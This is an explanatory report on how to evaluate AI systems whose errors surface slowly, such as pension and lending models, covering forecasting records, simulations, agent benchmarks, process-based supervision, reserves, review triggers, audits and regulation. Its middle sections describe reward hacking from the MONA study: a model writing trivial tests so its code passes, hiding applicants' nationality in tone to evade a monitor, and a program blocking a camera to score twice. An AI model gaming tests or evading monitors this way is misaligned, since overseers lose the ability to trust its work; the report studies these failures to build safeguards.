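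Picking the people with the best short-range records wouldn't have settled the argument, since they disagreed among themselves about as much as everyone else did. Nobody knows yet whose views about 2100 are right, so short-range skill may still be useful for long-range forecasting. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

Results from the same tournament also give reason for caution about turning points. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level. On the resolved questions overall, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Extending the trend would also have looked like the best way to forecast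 British death rates until about 2011.

A poor short-range record is a good reason to doubt an AI system's long-term answers. If a system can't forecast next year's inflation better than a simple formula, there is little reason to trust its forecast for 2050. A good record should count for much less than a poor one, and how much it counts should depend on how far the long-term answer relies on the same knowledge.

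### Simulated futures

Pension funds and insurers already test their plans on simulated futures. They use an economic scenario generator, a program that produces thousands of possible paths for interest rates, inflation and investment returns. It starts from today's values and moves them forward a year at a time, adding random shocks whose size and correlation are usually estimated from past data. A pension fund then applies its contribution rule to each path and counts how often it would run short of money.

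The results can look much more certain than they are. Suppose the generator assumes that returns average 7% a year with a standard deviation of 12 points. Over 30 years, the average return will be below 5% in about 18% of the simulated futures. With 10,000 futures, the margin of error from the random draws is less than one percentage point. But if the true long-run average is 6%, the real chance is 32%, and simulating more futures wouldn't correct the error. An AI system that chose its contribution rule to do well in this generator would also depend on the 7% assumption, which the fund needs to check.

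A better generator would also draw the long-run average at random. If the fund's best guess is 7% but could easily be off by 2 points, the chance of averaging below 5% rises to about 25%. This better reflects the fund's uncertainty, although someone still has to choose the 2 points.

In a stress test, the fund picks a few bad futures and works out what they would cost, without estimating how likely each one is. CalPERS's chief actuary did this in 1999 with his scenario of 4.4% returns. Combining shocks is useful because testing them one at a time understates the damage. For a payment due in 20 years, earning 5% instead of 7% raises the sum needed today by 46%. If retirees also live three years longer than expected, which adds roughly 9% to liabilities, the total increase is about 59%. A stress test can only include dangers that somebody thought of, and a board can ignore a good test, as CalPERS's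 did.

Simulation is more convincing as a test of how an AI system learns, because the tester knows the right answer. The fund could create 1,000 artificial histories in which death rates fall by 2% a year, start the system with an assumption of 1%, and give it the deaths one year at a time. The simple trend test needs 13 years to detect the error, and the fund could see whether the system detects it sooner. It should also run the system on 1,000 histories where 1% is correct. If the system abandons the right trend after three years in half of them, it is reacting to noise.

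Testing the system on simulated deaths would give evidence about its judgment, and a fund could collect that evidence in days. The evidence would apply only to the extent that the simulated deaths behave like real ones. If the tester leaves out flu winters and pandemics, a system that overreacts to them will pass.

### Running a simulated business

AI researchers have built similar tests for agents, AI systems that take a long series of actions by themselves. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock from suppliers by email and restocking the machine. Decisions about stock affect sales and cash long afterward in simulated time, but the simulation runs quickly.

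The shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, lasted about 18 simulated days. The model assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and so couldn't restock the vending machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails warning of imminent collapse, and declared the business closed. When fees kept appearing, it sent another email complaining that they were unauthorized. The original mistake was small and easy to fix, but the model based everything it did next on it, which a test with a single question and answer would not have shown.

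Later benchmarks cover longer periods and more complicated businesses. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. Its Arena version puts several agents in competition. *AutoVend* (2026) lists others that simulate a supermarket, an online store or a shop that sells across borders. Most of them score an agent mainly by the money it makes.

Simulated business benchmarks differ in how they simulate the people an agent deals with. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which an agent runs up to four online stores from one warehouse, describes a trade-off between realistic negotiation and repeatable conditions. In both versions of Vending-Bench, language models play the suppliers. Agents can haggle with them realistically, but the suppliers respond differently each time, so one agent may do better than another because it got easier suppliers. YC-Bench,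 which simulates a year at a startup, uses clients that follow fixed rules, so every agent faces the same conditions but never has to negotiate with a supplier. *E-Commerce Bench* tries to offer both, and it bases suppliers' minimum prices on real data.

These benchmarks are good at showing whether an agent loses track of its situation, forgets its plans or falls for a dishonest supplier, which all matter to a fund that wants an AI system to manage its affairs over many years. The benchmarks aren't designed to test whether the agent's beliefs about the real economy are right, and a simulated year of selling snacks can't be used to check a forecast of death rates in 2054.

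Someone could simulate 50 years of a pension fund in an afternoon, but the ranking of the systems tested would only reflect what the simulator's designers believed. Suppose two systems are identical except that one assumes death rates will fall by 1% a year and the other assumes 2%. The system whose assumption matches the rate built into the simulator will win.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

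People can judge how a system reached its answer even when no outcome is available. In process-based supervision, an overseer uses these judgments to train a model, rewarding each step rather than the final result. Uesato and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, take the idea further. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't want. It is especially hard to catch when it takes several steps, because each one can look harmless. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action with the highest value of

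reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

The second term encourages it to set up tricks that pay off later. MONA replaces that term with an overseer's opinion, so the system learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer tries to judge whether the action will be useful later, without seeing what it leads to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but training only encourages plans that look good to the overseer.

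MONA was designed to prevent reward hacking rather than to cope with slow feedback. But because the approval it relies on must not depend on what happens next, it works equally well whether the outcome is a day or 50 years away.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small experiments, giving both the same rewards. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made its code look good. It scored higher than the MONA version in training, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

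In another experiment, the model had to summarize each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary. The researchers invented data in which nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model with ordinary training hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. For example, when two applicants each had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote that the Welsh one had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and that the English one had "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

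In the last experiment, a simple program moved blocks around a grid and earned a point for pushing one into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first block. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score twice, but the MONA version didn't. The researchers also added random noise to the overseer's judgment. As the noise increased, the program had to plan further ahead by itself to do the job well, which brought it closer to the point where cheating began.

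The loan experiment also shows that reviewing a system's explanations can miss a problem. A monitor read every word of the summaries and found nothing wrong. The researchers exposed the trick by changing only the nationality and seeing whether the decision changed. This consistency check needs no repayment data, and a lender could run it on any detail that shouldn't affect the decision.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

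MONA gives up some performance. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible for a system trained with MONA to learn. In January 2025 they didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

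When feedback is slow, a system loses less by training on an expert's judgment instead of on outcomes. A Go program can play millions of games to the end and learn from the results, but a pension fund has no comparable supply of outcomes to learn from.

MONA also doesn't prevent one-step tricks, such as code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. Training can still reward the system for making its action look good to the overseer. In a pension fund, that might mean writing a persuasive report for a bad assumption. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as the overseer can accurately judge.

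Basing the approval on results to make it more objective brings the problem back. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right loan decision from it. The model being trained soon learned again to convey the nationality without the monitor detecting it, because the fixed copy responded to the summary's tone. Overseers can instead put more effort into their judgments. The paper suggests prediction markets, tournaments or even whole research projects, and a fund could justify that effort for a decision it makes every four years.

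More effort doesn't help much if everyone involved shares the same mistaken belief. If an overseer in the 1990s had shared the official forecasters' view of death rates, a system trained on that overseer's approval would have learned to repeat their error and give convincing reasons for it.

Reviewing the steps separately at least shows where the doubt lies. In the fund's case, an actuary can compare the membership data with the payroll, check the current death rates against recent deaths, and recalculate the contributions. These checks cover most of the steps, and a mistake in any of them could be expensive. For the assumption that death rates will fall by 1% a year until the 2070s, she can check that the system used the right evidence, but she can't predict the rates any further ahead than it can.

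## How should decisions be limited while the evidence is still coming?

The trustees of the hypothetical fund have to set this year's contributions even though nobody can tell them how fast death rates will fall before the 2070s. They can limit the damage from an undiscovered error and decide in advance when somebody has to look for one. Each of these precautions has drawbacks for the fund, even if the AI system was right all along.

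### Margins and reserves

The simplest precaution is to set aside more than the best estimate requires. In the earlier example, a fund that expects 7% a year needs $2,584 today for a $10,000 payment due in 20 years. If it sets aside $3,118 instead, it can still pay in full with returns of only 6%. If it does earn 7%, it will have $2,066 left over. Workers could have had higher pay or pensions with that money, or taxpayers could have kept it. It may end up benefiting other people instead.

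A margin protects the fund even if nobody knows where the error is. The extra $534 covers a shortfall of up to that amount, whether it comes from low returns, longer lives or a software bug. With returns of 5%, the fund would have needed $3,769.

The fund should keep its margin in a separate reserve, on top of the system's unaltered best estimate, rather than hide it in the death rates. If the trustees assume 5% fewer deaths than the best estimate, and that estimate is right, the A/E ratio will be about 1.05, and the fund's checks will keep showing an error that the trustees made on purpose. A separate reserve also lets everyone see what the caution costs.

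A visible reserve is tempting to spend, as CalPERS's surplus was in 1999, so the trustees should write down the conditions for releasing it when they create it. Based on the waiting times calculated earlier, the fund could, after observing four years of deaths, release most of a reserve held against a 10% error in the level of death rates. It should keep a reserve against a wrong trend in death rates for more than a decade. It can't use past returns to decide when to release a reserve against a wrong return assumption, because gathering enough evidence would take centuries.

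### Starting small and keeping a way back

A lender can limit its losses from a new AI system by letting it make only some of the decisions at first. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans a year, of which 5% default, and lets the system decide 10% of them in the first year, 25% in the second and 50% in the third. Over the three years, the system decides 8,500 loans instead of 30,000. If its loans default at 6% instead of 5%, there will be 85 extra defaults instead of 300.

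But if its loans default at 4%, the lender avoids only 85 defaults instead of 300. Starting small costs as much in this case as it saves in the other, so it is worthwhile only if a bad surprise is more likely than a good one or could be much larger. In lending, a bad surprise could be much larger, because a 5% default rate can fall by at most five points but could easily rise by ten.

The first stage will also expose only large errors. Once the first 1,000 loans have ended, the lender has about a 97% chance of detecting a default rate of 8%, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting 6%. The schedule above is too fast for that evidence to help, because none of the first year's three-year loans will have reached the end of its term when the system's share reaches 50%.

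The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, recommends that banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

A pension fund can adopt part of a recommended change, even though it can't apply a new return assumption to only a tenth of its promises. If the AI system's recommendation would cut contributions by $40 million a year, the trustees could cut them by $10 million and reconsider after the next experience study. The drawback, as with the Society of Actuaries' gradual revisions, is that if the recommendation is right, the fund will spend years correcting too little.

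The trustees should also ask which decisions they could undo. They can raise contributions again next year, but they may never be able to take back a permanent pension increase. For a retiree on $10,000 a year, a permanent 2% raise costs about $2,100 today if the fund pays it for 20 years and earns 7%. A one-time bonus of the same size costs $200, and the trustees can pay another next year if the money is still there. California's SB 400 and Equitable Life's guarantees were both permanent promises.

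However, reversible promises shift the risk to members. A retiree who can't count on next year's bonus can't safely sign a lease that depends on it, so they are worse off than one with a guaranteed raise, even if both end up receiving the same amount.

### Rules that adjust automatically

Some pension systems tie a term of the pension to a measurable quantity instead of relying on a forecast. Several European countries, for example, link the retirement age to life expectancy. If people live longer than predicted, they also work longer, and the cost rises less.

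Countries differ in how closely they tie the retirement age to life expectancy. In Denmark, the age rises by up to a year at a time to match gains in life expectancy. Parliament votes on it every five years, with 15 years' notice, and in 2025 it approved an age of 70 from 2040. The Netherlands began with a full link and weakened it after a 2019 agreement with unions and employers. Each extra year of life expectancy there now adds eight months to the retirement age, so the average retirement still grows by four months.

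Because these rules follow recent data, they also follow noise. Portugal's retirement age fell by three months in 2023, after the pandemic shortened lives. Denmark's long notice period gives workers time to plan, but the new age can be out of date by the time it takes effect. The rules also don't affect people who have already retired, whose pensions are the hardest part of the liability for a fund to change.

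Another objection is that the rule takes a larger share of retirement from people who die younger. If the retirement age rises from 67 to 68, someone who dies at 75 loses 12.5% of their retirement, while someone who dies at 90 loses about 4%. People in poorly paid manual jobs tend to die younger. This is a serious drawback, and a government can reduce it only by making exceptions, which weaken the rule.

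Sweden's state pension has a more general mechanism. Workers' contributions build up in accounts on paper, which grow with average wages, while most of the money goes straight to current retirees. Each year the pension agency calculates

balance ratio = (value of future contributions + buffer fund) / pensions owed

The value of future contributions is roughly a year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying money in and drawing it out, about 30 years. If the ratio falls below 1, the agency multiplies that year's growth in accounts and pensions by the ratio. When the ratio recovers, accounts and pensions grow faster than wages until they catch up.

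Suppose yearly contributions are 100, the buffer fund holds 400 and the system owes 3,500. The ratio is (3,000 + 400) / 3,500, or 0.971. If wages grow by 3%, accounts would normally grow by 3% too. Pensions already in payment would grow by only about 1.4%, because Sweden pays part of the expected growth in advance through a higher starting pension. With balancing, accounts barely grow and pensions fall by 1.5%.

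The rule also makes up for a trend error that Sweden built in deliberately. When a worker retires, the agency converts the account into a pension using recent death rates, with no allowance for future declines. If retirees then live longer, the amount owed rises, the ratio falls, and everyone's pension grows a little less, without anyone having to predict or even notice the change in death rates.

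The financial crisis triggered the mechanism for the first time. Pensions from the accounts fell by 3.0% in 2010, 4.3% in 2011 and 2.7% in 2014, with increases in the years between, and balancing ended in 2018. The system got through without a higher contribution rate. But in 2009 parliament softened the first cut by changing the formula to use a three-year average of the buffer fund, and the government lowered pensioners' taxes. The original design also had no matching rule for paying out a large surplus, so members shared the losses more reliably than the gains.

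The hypothetical fund could adopt its own rule, such as automatically raising contributions when its funded ratio drops below 90%. It would have to calculate that ratio with a discount rate the AI system doesn't influence. Otherwise the system could prevent the increase by recommending a higher return assumption.

### A trigger for the hypothetical fund

The trustees could also decide in advance what result would make them reconsider. For example, they could have an outside actuary review the death rates if the A/E ratio in any four-year experience study falls below 0.94 or rises above 1.06. Each study includes about 2,000 expected deaths. If flu, heat and similar causes move the yearly ratio by 3 points, the standard error is √(1/2,000 + 0.03²/4), or about 0.027.

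If the assumption is exactly right, the chance of a false alarm is 2.6% per study and about 17% over seven studies in 28 years. The table shows the chance of at least one alarm by the end of each study, assuming the studies are independent.

| Assumed death rates | By year 4 | By year 8 | By year 12 | By year 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 3% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| About 10% too high throughout | 93% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
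| Correct at first, then fall 1% a year instead of 2% | 10% | 60% | 97% | over 99% |
| 5% too low at first, with the same wrong trend | 11% | 15% | 50% | 94% |

A narrower band of 0.97 to 1.03 would raise the chance of catching the simple trend error by year 8 from 60% to 94%. But a correct assumption would then cause a false alarm in 27% of studies, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 28 years would be 88%. That might be acceptable if an alarm only starts a review, but it would be harmful if the fund changed its assumption after every alarm.

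The fund has to compare deaths with its original forecast, which is one reason to keep a prediction register. If it resets the level of its death rates after every study but keeps the wrong trend, each study has only about a 10% chance of raising an alarm, and the error has about even odds of going undetected for 28 years. The last row of the table is a reason to schedule regular reviews as well, perhaps every eight years, in which an actuary has to examine the trend even if no alarm has gone off.

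No such band is useful for the return assumption. With a volatility of 12 points, the average return over ten years has a standard error of 3.8 points. For a 7% assumption, a trigger with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off only if the ten-year average fell below −0.4% or rose above 14.4%. Monitoring the reasons for the assumption makes more sense. The trustees could call a review whenever long-term government bond yields have moved by a full point since they adopted the assumption, or whenever the assumption is half a point above the median of several outside forecasts. Either trigger could go off within months, though neither would prove that the assumption was wrong.

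Organizations that set their own thresholds can also move them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives the example of the US Social Security Administration, which aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023 but took 218. Its goal for 2025 was 215 days. The paper also describes a US border agency that was ahead of target on every measure it reported for its system for identifying dangerous travelers and cargo, but none of those measures covered accuracy or false positives. The fund's trustees should therefore have to get an outsider's agreement before widening the band, and should publish the reason.

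### Who should check

The Federal Reserve's guidance defines "effective challenge" as criticism by people with the expertise to find a problem, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it fixed. Equitable Life's appointed actuary had the standing but not the independence, because he was also the chief executive for much of the 1990s. As the history of return assumptions shows, the person who approves the hypothetical fund's return assumption should gain nothing from lower contributions or higher pensions. The same goes for whoever chooses the AI system and hires the auditor.

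The accuracy of an audit can also depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Duflo and others on pollution audits in India. Auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report that pollution was just within the legal limit. When Duflo's team assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the reports became more truthful.

An outside actuary should get the members' individual records, which CalPERS's reviewers did not have, and recalculate the results from them. If she uses an AI system, it should not be the one she is checking, and even another company's model may make the same mistakes. If an audit every four years cost $200,000, the fund would pay $2.50 a year for each of its 20,000 retirees. It could expect the audit to catch wrong data, wrong formulas and outdated death rates, but not a wrong trend.

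### Records that outlast the vendor

The company that built the AI system may close or withdraw the model long before the trend becomes clear, so the fund should save the predictions in a form it can read without the model. Death rates for 60 ages, two sexes and 50 future years come to 6,000 numbers, which fit in a small spreadsheet. The fund should also keep the input data, its instructions to the system, the model version, the explanation the system produced, and a record of what the trustees changed.

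A fund should insist on a contract that gives it the right to test the system, share the results with its auditor, and keep its records after the contract ends. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a license forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The vendor removed the clause after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been standard wording that nobody had questioned.

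Many trustees are far from doing this. Aon's survey of UK schemes found that 61% did not know how their advisers use AI, and 73% had not specifically assessed how their providers govern it (Actuarial Post, *TPR urges schemes to embrace AI opportunities responsibly*). Chris Varley of the consultancy Hymans Robertson points out that much AI probably reaches pension funds through IT purchasing, without a board decision (Actuarial Post, *The Pension Regulator's AI plan*). IT buyers tend to check cybersecurity and compatibility more than accuracy.

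### What UK and US regulators expect

In its AI plan of May 2026, The Pensions Regulator holds trustees accountable for decisions even when they delegate the work. It expects rigorous testing and monitoring when a scheme introduces AI and "on a regular basis afterwards", but doesn't specify how often. It warns that harm in pensions can take a long time to appear and can compound, but only in a passage about members who ask general AI tools for financial advice.

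The regulator followed the plan in October with guidance for trustees. One of the guidance's seven principles is that governance is ongoing rather than a single event. The guidance explains how trustees' existing duties apply to AI and doesn't create new ones. A working group the regulator convened added a practical guide in November, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR-convened working group sets out practical guide to AI for trustees* (2026).

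In July, the Society of Pension Professionals published the pensions industry's own voluntary framework for AI governance. Actuarial Post's *SPP launches AI Governance Framework for Pensions Industry* describes it as a practical guide for trustees, advisers and administrators. The framework encourages trustees to update their existing policies to match how their schemes already operate, according to Professional Pensions' *SPP issues AI governance framework for pension schemes* (2026).

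US banks have more detailed guidance but no obligation to follow it. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks' use of models since 2011. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends comparing predictions with outcomes, setting performance thresholds, and considering whether to recalibrate or redevelop a model if its results stay outside them. It also covers models bought from vendors and the risk that several models rely on the same assumption.

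The agencies will not criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, although they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices. They excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered it "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers a conventional statistical model that predicts mortgage defaults but not a language model that does the same job. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

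### What applies now under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most specific rules, but the EU has postponed most of the relevant ones. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, sets later dates for the rules on "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness or price their life insurance. The high-risk list doesn't appear to include a pension fund's assumptions about its members as a group.

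| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Logging, log retention, risk management and human oversight for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |
| Monitoring a system after its release and reporting serious incidents | Not postponed, but practical effect unclear |
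| EU guidance and a template for monitoring plans | Due by September 2, 2027 |
| Full compliance for systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Due by August 2, 2030 |

The third row is unclear because the law postponed the chapter that defines a high-risk system but not the separate article on monitoring. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay applies only to that chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the monitoring requirement as in force since August 2 for providers of AI in some regulated products. But it is hard to see how a company can have monitoring duties for a high-risk system before the rules that classify it as high-risk apply.

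A system that is on the market before the new dates is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, which may never happen. The exemption doesn't cover systems meant for use by public authorities. The company can keep selling new copies of an exempt system, so a lender could buy a credit-scoring system in 2028 that is exempt because the first copy went on sale in 2027.

Once the rules apply, companies will have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists logging among the duties postponed to December 2027. Six months is very short compared with the time these errors take to appear. If a lender deleted its log after six months, roughly nine-tenths of the defaults on a three-year loan would still be to come, assuming the default pattern used earlier. The hypothetical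 fund needs 13 years to detect a wrong trend with 80% power.

The six-month period is only a minimum, and companies must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. But that documentation describes how the system works, and an evaluator also needs to know what it decided in each case. The Act's monitoring duty is also limited, because it covers a system's performance only during its lifetime. If a lender replaces its model every six months, it will have retired each one before most of the defaults occur.

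### Should the law require evaluation to continue?

Ho and colleagues compare seven ways of evaluating AI by how long a period each one covers and whether it can show that the system caused a result. Benchmarks and attempts to make a system misbehave cover a short period before release. Audits, quality checks and performance reports can continue for years, but they don't show what would have happened without the system. Randomized trials do, but usually over a medium period. None of the seven both runs for a long period and shows causation, though the researchers note that quality checks could do both with a randomly chosen holdout.

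The researchers argue that much of the legal authority already exists in the US. Federal agencies have to measure their performance, plan evaluations and test what they buy, and White House guidance from 2025 calls for contracts that allow ongoing monitoring of AI. But any new administration can withdraw that guidance, so they consider it less durable than a law.

Cost is a strong objection, and the record of existing evaluation laws suggests that requiring evaluations without funding them tends to produce paperwork. In 2018 Congress required agencies to plan evaluations but gave them no dedicated money. The Treasury, with over 100,000 staff, has fewer than five full-time evaluators. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications in 2024 that affected people's rights, and its 2025 evaluation plan mentioned none of them.

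Ho and colleagues also consider the objection that evaluation slows innovation. They accept that pointless procedure is a risk, but argue that good evidence helps useful products spread. Their case is stronger for slow errors than for fast ones. The delay comes from requirements to finish testing before release, which can't apply to a 30-year outcome. A lender can start using a system today and compare its predictions with defaults later.

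Keeping an evaluator in existence for decades is a harder problem. A US government office that had completed more than 120 evaluations since 2015 no longer exists, but MDRC, a nonprofit founded in the 1970s with money from the Ford Foundation and federal agencies, still runs randomized trials of social programs. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar organization for AI. For a pension fund, the simplest approach may be to put the cost of the next 30 years of reviews into a separate account when it adopts the system.

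Privacy is another objection, because keeping records longer exposes people to leaks and misuse for longer. EU law already limits how long some records can be kept. A company may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias in a high-risk system, but it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If the bias returns in a later group of loans, the company may no longer have the earlier data for comparison.

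The conflict is much milder for the pension fund, which can check its death rates using yearly totals by age, sex and pension size, without names. A lender has to link each decision to a borrower's repayments for years. It could replace names with codes and let an independent body hold the key, but investigations would be slower and someone might steal the key. It would also have to decide how long to keep data on rejected applicants, who never became customers and gain little from the record.
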